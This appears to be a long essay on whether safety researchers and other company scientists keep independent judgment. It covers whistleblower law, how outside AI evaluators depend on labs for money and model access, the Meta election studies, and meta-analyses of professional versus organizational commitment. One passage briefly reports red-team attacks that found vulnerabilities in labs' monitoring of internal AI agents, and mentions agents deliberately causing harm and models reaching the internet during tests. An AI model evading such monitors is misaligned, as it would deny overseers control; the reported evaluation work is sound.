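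SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to stop them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The term covers certain incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

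Safety researchers thus have some of the protection a lawyer has when she reports to the board, but not her duty to report, so a researcher who uses SB 53 has to explain to her manager why she chose to. SB 53's threshold is also high. A model that conceals its errors from customers might worry every safety researcher who heard about it and still fall far short of a catastrophe.

SB 53 protects reports to California's attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company who supervise the employee or can deal with the problem. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 argued that safety staff need to consult outside experts, but the act does not protect consultation with researchers at other labs or universities. Employers therefore still control most of their employees' contact with the profession.

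Existing federal whistleblower protections mostly depend on the kind of law a company may have broken. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for instance, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected securities fraud, so it does little for someone worried about a dangerous model that breaks no law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. As introduced, the bill would protect employees and contractors who report a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if no one has broken a law. They could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and an employer could not make them waive these rights.

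In the European Union, a general whistleblower directive from 2019 also covers people who report violations of the AI Act. Under the Act's timetable, that protection began on August 2, 2026. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, and allows them to go directly to the authorities. They may also go public in some circumstances, such as when the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. This is more than SB 53 offers, although the report has to concern a breach of the law. The directive takes effect through the national laws of the member states, so a lab researcher in San Francisco may be unable to rely on it.

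## The view that the outside community depends on the labs

Outside colleagues can help the packaging chemist only if they are free to disagree with her firm. Suppose the firm supplies film samples to the university laboratory that would check her measurements, and also pays two of the laboratory's doctoral students. The professor may avoid a dispute without lying, by choosing a different plastic for next year's project. The chemist, hearing no outside criticism of the standard test, could reasonably decide that her result was a fluke.

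The case against relying on the AI safety community is similar. An employer that controls something a scientist's reference group needs can influence the group's standards without threatening anyone, just by working with the outsiders it finds reasonable. Those outsiders get early access to models, so they write the papers that others cite, while equally able critics have less to publish. After some years, a safety researcher at a lab may find that the outsiders she most respects agree with her employer. She will take this as independent confirmation, although her employer helped to select them, whereas with no outside community she would know that she had no such confirmation.

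A group that depends on the labs can still criticize them. An evaluator that works with four labs can risk annoying one of them. It would find it harder to publish a conclusion that all four disliked, for instance that nobody should build the next generation of models yet.

### Money

The two best-known independent evaluators have opposite policies on payment. METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models. It also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, described an earlier policy of accepting donations from individual lab employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of METR's funding. Despite its stricter policy, METR received about $71 million in commitments over the six months to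 August 2026, according to its *Updates*. This is good evidence that a safety group can pay its staff without the labs' money.

Apollo Research generally charges the organizations it works for the market rate, because it wants evaluation to become a normal industry. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, as well as other grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Staff may not work on the evaluation of a company in which they have a financial interest. These rules remove the crudest incentives, but an evaluator that depends on fees still has an incentive to keep its clients.

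Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they examine may start "rubber stamping". They cite Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Insurers or an industry-wide levy could fund AI auditors instead, but there is little evidence on how well such arrangements work. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular one.

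OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or free use of its models. The company writes in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that some decline payment and that payment never depends on the findings, but it gives no amounts. Nobody seems to have published how much the labs pay outside safety groups in total, or what share of those groups' income comes from the labs.

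Philanthropic money also creates dependence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists two grants from the funder Coefficient Giving on its *Support us* page, $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026. A group with one very large donor has to care what that donor thinks, whether or not the donor agrees with the labs. Philanthropic money can also come from lab wealth. Some Anthropic employees have pledged part of their shares to charity, and a charity that hopes to receive some of this money has a reason to want Anthropic to prosper.

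### Access to unreleased models

Outside evaluators can find new donors, but they can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it gives them access. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI lists METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes among the outside groups it has worked with. It gave outside assessors early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. For GPT-5, it also let several organizations read the model's chain of thought.

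Assessors sign nondisclosure agreements in return, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI describes this as a check for confidential information and factual errors, but the contract excerpts it released in November 2025 have broader terms. One lets assessors publish noncommercial research only with the company's written approval and does not limit the grounds for refusal. It also treats the outputs of unreleased models, and any work the assessor produced using them, as confidential. Another lifts most confidentiality after two years and lets researchers publish results from publicly available versions.

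The difficult case is therefore a model that is never released. If outside testers found a fault so serious that OpenAI abandoned the model, they might need OpenAI's permission to tell other researchers, who could be about to build something similar.

METR obtained better terms for its first Frontier Risk Report in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read their chains of thought and examine non-public evidence about the risk of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies. Each company received a private report and decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control over the public report. This protects secrets, but a company could still make a true conclusion look poorly supported by withholding the evidence for it.

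Confidentiality also restricts what evaluators say elsewhere. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) tells staff not to comment on labs on the basis of non-public information, and the researchers who test an unreleased model refer to it only by a codename. These precautions are sensible, since no lab would admit evaluators who leaked its information, but they keep some of the best-informed outsiders from using what they know in public arguments about a lab.

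Labs also control how long a test lasts. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days. They add that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could cost them access to the next model. Employees of METR and Apollo are among the paper's many authors, so it partly describes their own position. The paper gives no example of an evaluator who softened a report.

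A lab may have good reasons to restrict access. OpenAI promised to review its own approach after a misconfigured test environment let models reach the public internet during outside cybersecurity evaluations. If a lab tightened its rules after such an incident, outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of the change was for security and how much was for the lab's convenience.

### Expected jobs and people who move

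The hope of a job probably most influences people who have not yet been hired. A doctoral student who wants to work at a lab may choose problems that labs want solved, perhaps without noticing, long before anyone there has heard of him. There seem to be no published figures on how many outside safety researchers want, seek or refuse jobs at the labs, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Researchers also move between labs, evaluators and government institutes, as the three OpenAI dismissed in 2026 had done, though nobody seems to have counted how many do. These moves can improve scrutiny, because former lab employees know where to look for problems, but they also mean that evaluators may be judging the work of friends or of past or future managers.

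The field is so small that dependence on the labs is hard to avoid. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized safety evaluators employed only a few hundred people full-time. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, Apollo had 15 to 20, and AISI had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. A lab could unintentionally do serious damage to one of the smaller groups by hiring five of its people. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction. These would reduce conflicts of interest but make it harder for a new evaluator to find experienced staff.

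### Posts shared between universities and companies

A university post could solve part of the problem, because the company wouldn't control the scientist's whole salary. The best evidence on such arrangements comes from older industries. *Work Roles and Careers of R&D Scientists in Network Organizations* (Lam, 2005) covers five large technology and pharmaceutical companies in Britain. Between 1999 and 2001, Lam conducted 49 interviews at the companies and 15 with their academic partners. Three of the companies relied heavily on what she calls "linked scientists", whose work spanned a firm and a university.

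Some linked scientists were professors who kept their full university positions while collaborating with a firm. Others were postdoctoral researchers, formally attached to the university, who worked on a firm's projects for two or three years. Doctoral students could also be linked scientists if the firm helped choose and fund them. One computing company set up a mathematics institute with its partner university and filled it with company researchers, jointly appointed academics and students whom both sides supervised.

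The professors gained access to industrial problems without giving up secure jobs or their place among academic colleagues. That security makes it much easier for them to judge independently, since a firm that dislikes a professor's conclusion can end the project but not her career. The arrangement also helped the companies. One professor told Lam that his partner firm would otherwise have had to offer top researchers jobs for life to attract them.

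The main drawback for the academics was confidentiality, which many found difficult because it could deprive them of recognition. It was most dangerous for postdocs who needed publications to get a permanent job. A professor also complained that a company's questions could be "the wrong kind of problems" for earning credit in his own field. Companies could also influence people who had no contract with them. A research director at the pharmaceutical firm said that a close relationship with a lecturer let the firm influence what doctoral students worked on. One telecommunications company had paid for a professor's appointment on condition that he work in broad areas of interest to it.

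Lam warned that her sample was small and that her interviewees may have been insiders who had done well from the arrangements. She did not study AI labs, where a professor may also need the company's models and computing power. Such a professor could be free to speak about a lab but still hesitate because her students need its computers or hope to work there. How much a shared post protects a professor therefore seems to depend on how much of her research could continue if the company withdrew.

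### The Meta election studies

Refusing a company's money does not remove its influence, as a group of academics found when they studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Meta, which owns both platforms, paid for the research and supplied staff to work with the academics, who took no payment. The academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results, and they planned 17 papers. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) credited them with "full operational and intellectual independence".

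Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded that the research was rigorous and trustworthy but had "independence by permission", and that other collaborations should not copy the project. He discussed his requirements for independent research with Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

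| What Wagner thinks independence requires | What happened in the project |
|---|---|
| Not relying entirely on the company for funding | Meta paid for the study, though not the academics |
| Access to the raw data | The academics could check code but could not analyze individual users' data themselves |
| Learning from company staff how the platform works | They learned a great deal, but perhaps only what they knew to ask about |
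| Guiding which work comes first | Both sides decided, with guidance from Meta |

Former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information. In one case, academics believed that Meta had refused them data on who follows whom. After a journal accepted their paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that they could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was a misunderstanding.

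Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the experiments on users' feeds first, which they expected to show the smallest effects. There was an innocent reason for this order, since experiments were quicker to analyze and easier to publish. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook had done little to polarize voters, and Meta claimed more in its public statement than Wagner thought the evidence supported.

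One of these experiments compared Facebook's ordinary feed, which an algorithm arranges, with a feed that showed the newest posts first. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent smaller in the ordinary feed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to its feed around the election to reduce misinformation, which the paper on the experiment had not reported. In a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 percent over a period that overlapped with the experiment. The emergency changes may therefore explain much of the ordinary feed's apparent benefit. Bagchi and colleagues allowed for other influences, such as a surge in misinformation after the election, and the public still does not know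 exactly when most of the changes took effect.

The academics were honest and had the final say over their papers, but they still compared two feeds while the company was altering one of them. An outside evaluator has the same problem if a lab changes a model during a test, and Brundage and colleagues report that this happens.

### What outsiders with ties have achieved

The study by Bagchi and colleagues is also good evidence against the argument from dependence. They got their data from Meta under a data-sharing agreement and published a criticism of research that Meta had celebrated, without having to show it to the company first. A company can evidently give outsiders access without keeping the power to approve their papers. It can also let the access lapse, and by the time of their study Facebook had not updated the data since 2022.

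AI evaluators have published unwelcome findings too. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR reported a similar exercise and result at OpenAI in October, with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research. The companies had invited these attacks to find weaknesses, so publication probably embarrassed them less than an unexpected accusation would have. Still, a critic with no ties to either company could not have tested the systems.

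Outsiders who refuse all cooperation with the labs can speak freely, but they often lack the information to judge a lab's work. A lab may remove dangerous details from a safety report, and readers cannot know whether it has removed embarrassing ones as well. METR read an unredacted version of one Anthropic report, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Cooperation can also change a company's work. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outside assessors to criticize its tests of how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. OpenAI changed the tests in response and published its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations.

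Legal rights of access would make outsiders less reliant on the labs' goodwill. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, expected that in August 2026 the EU's AI Office would become the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over the most advanced AI. The EU's code of practice also commits signatories to independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators, but signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026.

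### Observations that would settle the question

The most direct evidence would be how labs treat evaluators who have published something damaging. If the outside community depends on the labs, these evaluators would get the next model later than milder colleagues, or not at all. METR's experience is encouraging so far, since it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release in September 2026, six months after it had reported the gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. A report that delayed a profitable model would be a harder test.

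Researchers could also give the same evidence about a public model to groups with and without ties to its developer. If the groups with ties consistently judged the model more favorably, dependence would be a likely explanation, especially if they did not favor other companies' models too. When only the groups with ties have seen the evidence, a public record of every report that a lab delayed, changed or refused would help, because a short list of published reports could mean either that evaluators found little or that companies approved little.

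One could also test the influence of careers by comparing what researchers wrote about a lab in the two years before they joined it with what similar researchers who never applied wrote about it. If future employees became less critical as the job approached, the prospect of a job would be affecting their judgment. If labs regularly hired people who had recently embarrassed them, young researchers would have less reason to hold back criticism.

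Large grants with no connection to the labs provide another test. If a lack of independent funding had held outside groups back, those that receive such grants should take up questions that all the labs would prefer to leave alone. If they keep choosing the same questions, the reason must be access, expected jobs or sincere agreement with the labs. Asking researchers which projects they considered and dropped, and why, would help to separate these explanations.

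## How strongly the two commitments correlate, and under what conditions

Outside colleagues can protect a scientist's judgment only if she still cares about her discipline after some years with a company. Surveys since the late 1960s have mostly found that people who are more committed to their profession tend to be more committed to their employer too. Gouldner's single scale implies the opposite, that loyalty to an employer displaces loyalty to a profession. The correlation is only moderate on average, and it is weak in some workplaces, including the corporate laboratories that most resemble the packaging firm's.

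### The meta-analyses

According to Chang and Choi, Mathieu and Zajac (1990) found a correlation of .42 between organizational and professional commitment, after correcting for the unreliability of the questionnaires. Their paper, *A Review and Meta-Analysis of the Antecedents, Correlates, and Consequences*, reports 48 meta-analyses, each combining the results of many studies, on organizational commitment and factors that might be related to it.

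Jean Wallace's 1993 meta-analysis focused on the relationship between professional and organizational commitment. Chang and Choi give her corrected correlation as .43, while Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah (2002), in *Commitment to Organization Versus Commitment to Profession*, give it as .45. Wallace combined 15 studies according to her own abstract, 11 according to Chang and Choi, and 25 according to Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah. Her own figure is the safest. The others may come from counting different things, because one publication can cover several groups of people. For example, Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah's table of earlier research has 17 samples from only 10 publications.

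Ten of those 17 samples consisted of accountants, as did more than half of Wallace's, so the average correlations may not hold for chemists. Wallace also warned that most of her studies were North American.

In 2000, Lee, Carswell and Allen published a meta-analysis of occupational commitment that drew on 76 samples, with between 746 and 15,774 people in each analysis. They found that occupational commitment was positively related to organizational commitment, and that the strength of the relation depended on how compatible the profession was with the employer.

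Cooper (2002), in *The construct of work commitment*, combined 80 correlations from 27,351 people. The average was .35 before correction and .42 after, the same as Mathieu and Zajac's. But the corrected correlations varied a lot between settings (standard deviation .18). If they follow a bell curve, about 95 percent of them lie between .07 and .77, so the average is a poor guide to any particular company.

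Cooper also reports evidence on Gouldner's idea that people devoted to their field are the ones ready to leave their employer. Professional commitment had almost no relation to whether people left (−.06, from 16 correlations and 3,676 people), and people with more of it were somewhat less likely to intend to leave (−.29). Organizational commitment predicted both leaving (−.23) and intending to leave (−.57) much better.

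More recent research has mostly examined what the commitments predict. *A meta-analysis of the relationship between occupational commitment and job performance*, published in 2019, combined 69 studies and found that occupational commitment helped to predict performance even after allowing for emotional attachment to the employer. The two attitudes are therefore distinct, although QIC-WD, citing the same work, describes the association between them as strong. Greco, Porck and Walter (2022) examined identification with the team, the organization and the profession in 557 samples totaling 179,442 people. Identification with the organization was among the best predictors of attitudes toward the organization. The pattern was less clear for attitudes toward the profession, so a scientist's identification with her profession may predict her professional attitudes less well than the term suggests.

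### What these correlations mean for individual scientists

Suppose that 1,000 scientists answer both questionnaires and that their scores jointly follow a normal distribution, the two-dimensional version of the bell curve. By definition, 500 of them are above the median, or middle score, in professional commitment. The share of these 500 who are also above the median in organizational commitment is

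share = ½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

where arcsin(*r*) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is *r*. When *r* is .43, the angle is about .444. Dividing it by π gives .14, and adding one half gives .64, or 64 percent. When *r* is .17, the angle is about .171 and the share is 55 percent.

| Correlation | Share also above the median in organizational commitment | Number out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 250 |
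| .17 | 55% | 277 |
| .33 | 61% | 304 |
| .43 | 64% | 321 |
| 1 | 100% | 500 |

Even with a correlation of .43, 179 of the 500 scientists with above-median professional commitment are below the median in commitment to their employer. A research director who assumed that scientists committed to their profession were also above the median in commitment to their employer would be wrong about more than a third of them. With a correlation of .17, the assumption would be only slightly more accurate than chance.

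These two figures are not quite comparable, because Wallace's average of .43 is corrected for unreliable questionnaires and Chang and Choi's .17 is not. Correction raises their result to about .22, which corresponds to a share of 57 percent. The correlation among the Korean researchers is still below Wallace's average, but by less than it was before correction.

### Fit between profession and employer

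Compatibility between profession and employer, the condition that Lee, Carswell and Allen identified, is the most relevant one for scientists in industry. An employer is compatible with a profession when its goals, values, procedures and work standards are consistent with the profession's. QIC-WD gives the example of a lawyer, who would fit better in a law firm than in a chemical company. Glaser's explanation by shared goals leads to the same expectation.

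In the table that Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah compiled, the two commitments correlate much more weakly among accountants who work in "non-professional" organizations. Aranya and Ferris found a correlation of .45 among 1,074 accountants in 1984, but only .14 among 942 who worked in such organizations. In 1986, Lachman and Aranya found correlations of .47 and .51 in two groups of accountants and .19 in a third group, who worked in non-professional organizations. An accountant at a packaging firm has the same training as one at an accounting firm, but her commitment to accountancy is a much weaker predictor of her commitment to her employer.

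The label "non-professional" refers to the type of organization, not the quality of the work. In 1965 the sociologist W. Richard Scott defined a professional organization as one where most members are professionals, their work is central to the mission, and the organization's goals largely match theirs. Wallace revisited the distinction in a 1995 study of lawyers in law firms and in other organizations. Her examples of professional organizations included law firms, accounting firms, medical clinics and research institutes.

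A company laboratory is hard to classify by Scott's definition. Most people in the packaging firm's laboratory are scientists, but the firm exists to sell film, and chemists are a small part of its staff. An AI lab comes closer to meeting the definition because the whole company depends on the work of its researchers and engineers, but people dispute whether its goals agree with theirs. The accountants' results therefore suggest a low correlation at the packaging firm, while the correlation at an AI lab could fall anywhere in the range.

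How an employer treats professionals from day to day may matter as much as what kind of organization it is. Thornton examined how junior college teachers were evaluated and supervised, and what authority they had over subordinates. The two commitments were more likely to be compatible when the college handled these matters by professional criteria. This is encouraging for companies, which can have chemists evaluate other chemists' work even if they cannot change their business.

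However, none of these comparisons randomly assigned people to employers. Lachman and Aranya found that accountants in professional settings were also more committed to their profession, and this may be because the accountants who care most about accountancy seek out accounting firms. Such self-selection could partly explain the difference in correlations. Adopting professional standards of supervision might therefore not strengthen the correlation among an employer's existing staff.

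### Rank, occupation and the reason for staying

Wallace found that the two commitments correlate more strongly among managers than among other professionals. Thomas Rotondi's 1975 study of business graduates found the same pattern, with a correlation of .43 among 140 managers and .20 among 47 non-managers. Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah suggest that managers have more invested in the organization and that their professional and organizational roles overlap more. Companies could also be promoting the scientists who show both kinds of commitment. If so, the managers who decide whether the packaging chemist may publish would seldom have felt they had to choose between profession and firm, and they might find it hard to understand why she feels she must.

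Wallace also found that the two commitments correlated more strongly in more professionalized occupations, but the way she grouped people makes this result difficult to interpret. The highly professionalized group included nurses, scientific staff at universities and most accountants, but she put accountants from non-professional organizations in the less professionalized group, along with insurance agents and personnel managers. Her comparison of occupations was therefore partly a comparison of employers, and some of the difference may be due to fit rather than professionalization.

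The reason a person stays with an employer makes a larger difference. Cooper calculated separate averages for three forms of commitment, which are wanting to stay, needing to stay and feeling obliged to stay. Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah measured the same three forms among 545 staff of public and private research organizations in Malaysia, about a tenth of whom had doctorates.

| Form of commitment to the employer | Correlation with professional commitment in Cooper's meta-analysis (corrected) | Correlation among Malaysian research staff (uncorrected) |
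|---|---|---|
| Wanting to stay (affective) | .47 (5,120 people) | .43 |
| Needing to stay (continuance) | −.09 (1,528 people) | .15 |
| Feeling obliged to stay (normative) | .24 (972 people) | .52 |

In both columns, professional commitment correlates positively with wanting to stay with an employer but has little correlation with needing to stay. If chemists stay at a firm because they would lose generous pay by leaving, the firm has little reason to expect them to be unusually devoted to chemistry. The columns give different results for feeling obliged to stay, but Cooper's figure is based on only three correlations.

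The wording of the statements probably explains part of the Malaysian result. Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah measured professional commitment with only three statements, one each on pride, moral obligation and the disruption of leaving. Each statement was the best predictor of the matching form of organizational commitment. Someone who says she is morally obliged to stay in her profession may tend to feel obliged to stay anywhere.

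Cooper found more extreme corrected correlations: .99 between needing to stay with an employer and needing to stay in an occupation, and .97 between feeling obliged to stay with each. Each figure was based on three correlations and 1,173 people. These correlations are too high to reflect two separate loyalties. Either the questionnaire statements were so similar that people gave the same answers twice, or leaving the employer would have meant leaving the occupation.

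The correlation also depends on which professional scale researchers use. Cooper found an average corrected correlation of .33 between organizational commitment and "professionalism", based on eight correlations and 1,468 people. Researchers usually measured professionalism with a set of statements that Richard Hall published in 1968. The results varied so much that the likely range for a given setting extended below zero. Evidence from statements about pride or career may therefore not show whether loyal employees hold to professional standards.

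### Researchers with doctorates at two Korean electronics firms

Chang and Choi's study is the closest match to scientists in a corporate laboratory. They approached 310 people in the central research facilities of two large companies, and 204 replied. The respondents' average age was 33, and nearly all were men. Eighty-six percent had doctorates in engineering and the rest in natural sciences, and about half had earned them in the United States. They averaged 5.00 out of 7 for commitment to the profession and 4.88 for commitment to the company, a difference that chance could easily explain.

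The correlation of .17 is low and imprecise. With 204 people, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about .03 to .30, so the relation is probably positive but could be close to zero. Even after correction, the correlation is only about one standard deviation below the average in Cooper's meta-analysis. The result from the two firms is therefore within the usual variation and doesn't need a special explanation, although one would expect a low correlation where a company's goals differ from those of science.

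The correlation between professional and organizational commitment was .33 among researchers in higher management positions and .12 among junior managers. Chang and Choi took this to confirm Wallace's finding about rank. The difference is in the same direction as Wallace's, but the significance levels they report imply that the higher group had only a little over 40 people, so a gap of this size could well be due to chance.

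Chang and Choi were mainly interested in how the two commitments change after someone joins a firm. They considered three possibilities, borrowed from research on work and private life. Satisfaction in one area might spill over into the other, the two might be independent, or a person might compensate for disappointment in one by committing more to the other. They expected compensation. A new researcher would arrive enthusiastic, discover after some months that the company was not what she had hoped for, and turn back to her profession to justify her years of training. Later she would get used to the company, and her commitment to it would recover.

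They divided the researchers into seven groups by time at the firm:

| Time at the firm | People | Average commitment to the company | Average commitment to the profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 months | 34 | 5.28 | 5.19 |
| 3–6 months | 24 | 5.39 | 4.83 |
| 7–12 months | 27 | 4.56 | 5.38 |
| 13–18 months | 43 | 4.62 | 4.89 |
| 19–24 months | 31 | 4.64 | 5.00 |
| 25–36 months | 24 | 4.74 | 4.76 |
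| 37 months or more | 21 | 5.25 | 4.86 |

On average, people who had been at the company for 7 to 12 months were much less committed to it, and more committed to their profession, than people who had been there for 3 to 6 months. This is the best evidence for compensation. After the first year or so, the two averages no longer moved in clearly opposite directions.

The evidence for opposite curves is weaker than it looks in the table. In the full sample, commitment to the company followed a curve, but commitment to the profession only declined slightly with time. The opposite curves appeared when Chang and Choi limited the analysis to the 93 people in their first 14 months. Each curve explained about 3 percent of the variation and was significant only at the .10 level, which is looser than the usual .05. The researchers also tried several periods after seeing the data, which makes a chance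 finding more likely.

Each researcher in the study answered the questionnaire only once, so the "movements" are differences between people who joined at different times. The higher company commitment after three years may mean that researchers grew fonder of the firm, or that those who disliked it had left. Chang and Choi acknowledged this problem but thought it less serious for the early months, because the newer groups did not differ significantly in age, discipline or previous experience, and the firms' personnel managers reported no major policy changes. Following the same recruits from their first week would be a much better test.

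Even if the two averages moved in opposite directions, that would also not prove that individuals trade one loyalty for the other. During the first year, everyone's commitment to the company could fall and everyone's commitment to the profession could rise, while the people with the highest scores on one scale still had the highest scores on the other. The correlation could stay positive because it depends on how people rank within the group.

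### Possible causes of the correlation

Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah concluded from their survey that stronger professional commitment would probably strengthen each form of organizational commitment, and vice versa. Their data do not support this, because they surveyed people only once and did not try to change anyone's commitment. They would have found the same correlation if attachment to a firm made people think better of their profession.

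Studies that follow people over time can help show which commitment comes first, though they are still less common than single surveys. Vandenberg and Scarpello (1994), in *A longitudinal assessment of the determinant relationship between employee commitments*, used repeated measurements to examine whether commitment to the occupation comes before commitment to the employer, as earlier research had suggested. Spurk, Hofer and colleagues, in *Occupational Commitment From a Life Span Perspective*, reviewed 125 articles and criticized earlier meta-analyses for treating occupational commitment as static. Even if one commitment consistently came first, the reason could be a third factor that affects it sooner than the other.

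Job satisfaction is an obvious candidate. In Cooper's meta-analysis it had a corrected correlation of .59 with organizational commitment and .40 with professional commitment. If satisfaction were the only thing connecting the two, one would expect them to correlate at .59 × .40, or about .24. The actual figure was .42. The standard formula for removing a third variable gives the correlation that would remain among equally satisfied people:

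(.42 − .59 × .40) ÷ √[(1 − .59²) × (1 − .40²)] ≈ .25

So satisfaction could account for a large part of the relation between the two commitments, but probably not all of it. The calculation is rough because it combines averages from different sets of studies. Satisfaction may also be a result of the commitments rather than a cause, in which case controlling for it would be a mistake.

Autonomy at work could have a similar effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Antecedents of Career Commitment* (2021) found that autonomy was a relatively strong predictor of career commitment, and autonomy is also a plausible reason to like an employer. If the packaging firm gave its chemists more say over their experiments, both commitment scores might rise even if neither commitment strengthened the other.

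Departures can also create a correlation. A firm might hire 1,000 scientists whose two commitments are unrelated, with 250 strongly committed to both field and firm, 250 only to the field, 250 only to the firm and 250 to neither. If 100 of those committed only to the field leave, 400 scientists strongly committed to the field remain, and 250 of them (62.5 percent) are also committed to the firm. Among the other scientists, the share is still 50 percent. A survey would then find a positive correlation even though nobody's commitments had changed. Cooper's finding that professional commitment barely predicts leaving suggests that departures are not the main explanation in general, but they could still matter at a firm where scientists have many other offers.

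### Which loyalty prevails in a conflict

A correlation does not show which loyalty is stronger. If every scientist at the packaging firm raised her rating of the firm by one point, its correlation with professional commitment would stay the same. Comparing average scores does not show which is stronger either, because a 5 for gladly staying with the company until retirement may represent a very different sacrifice from a 5 for gladly staying in the profession until then.

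The usual questionnaires also do not cover what people would do in a conflict, so the packaging chemist's answers would not show whether she would press for publication after her managers had asked her to wait. Two chemists with identical scores could decide differently because one has a mortgage, or because one thinks the faulty test is more dangerous than the other does.

Some researchers believe that having both commitments protects against the excesses of each. Baugh and Roberts studied 114 engineers at an American military depot in 1994 and found that those with high scores on both were the most satisfied with their jobs. According to Ab. Rahman and Hanafiah, Baugh and Roberts suggested that the commitments could act as a "check and balance". Professional commitment might keep a loyal employee from becoming an "organization man", and commitment to the employer might keep a specialist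 from doing excellent work that the organization cannot use. This is plausible, but Baugh and Roberts did not measure whether the engineers ever objected to anything, so we can't tell whether the satisfied engineers had an employer who listened to their objections or had stopped having any.

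## Whether professional commitment makes people object

Accountants and lawyers who identify strongly with their profession are more likely to say they would report or formally challenge misconduct. There is much less evidence on whether they actually do. No comparable study of scientists or engineers in companies seems to exist, so any conclusion about the packaging chemist has to rest on studies of other occupations.

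### Auditors whose supervisors break the rules

Taylor and Curtis (2007), in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms*, gave 120 senior auditors at one international accounting firm three scenarios in which a supervisor violated the American accountants' code of conduct. In one, the supervisor told the auditor to sign off on a procedure that nobody had completed. In another, the supervisor had received a job offer from the client and then personally did checks that junior staff normally do. In the third, the supervisor drove a car from the stock of the dealership under audit and discouraged the auditor from repeating some of the previous years' checks.

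The auditors rated how likely they were to report the violation inside the firm, how far up they would pursue it, and whether they would support a colleague who reported it. They also rated statements about their profession, such as "I feel a responsibility to uphold the standards of public accounting", and said whether they felt more committed to the firm or to the people they worked with. Finally, they judged how serious each violation was and how responsible they were for reporting it. Taylor and Curtis found these correlations:

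| | Likelihood of reporting | How far they would pursue it | Support for a colleague who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification with the profession | .37 | .25 | .22 |
| Commitment to the firm over colleagues | .26 | .27 | About 0 |
| Seriousness of the violation and responsibility to report it | .64 | .57 | .15 |

Professional identification is associated with about 14 percent of the variation in the stated likelihood of reporting. On the questionnaire's printed scale, a low number means strong identification, so this result supports Taylor and Curtis only if they reversed the scale before calculating it. Their discussion implies that they did.

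How serious auditors thought a violation was mattered more than how strongly they identified with the profession, but the two are connected. Auditors who identified more with the profession also took the violations more seriously (r = .33). When perceived seriousness is held constant statistically, the correlation between professional identification and likelihood of reporting falls from .37 to about .22. Professional commitment may therefore affect reporting partly by changing how serious people think a problem is.

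When Taylor and Curtis considered all three influences together, professional identification no longer predicted how far the auditors would pursue a report, but commitment to the firm did. An accounting firm's business depends on its reputation for honest audits, so reporting in these stories served both the firm and the profession, and the competing loyalty was to colleagues. A chemist's loyalty to the packaging firm, by contrast, may conflict with her professional standards.

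The auditors answered anonymously, but during a training session their firm had organized, and the instructors stayed in most of the rooms. That may help to explain the average likelihood of 73 out of 100. Curtis and Taylor (2009) surveyed 122 auditors for *Whistleblowing in public accounting* and found that they were less willing to report if doing so would reveal their identity. The packaging chemist could hardly stay anonymous, because everyone in the laboratory knows who measured the film.

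### Company lawyers and two ways of objecting

The auditors in these studies worked for accounting firms, but a company's own lawyers, like its chemists, work among people from other professions. Gunz and Gunz (2019), in *Ethical Challenges in the Role of In-House Counsel*, describe their 2007 study of 484 such lawyers in Canada. The lawyers placed themselves on a scale from "lawyer with captive client" to "employee of organization who happens to have law degree". Half chose the midpoint, a third leaned toward the lawyer end and 17 percent leaned toward the employee end.

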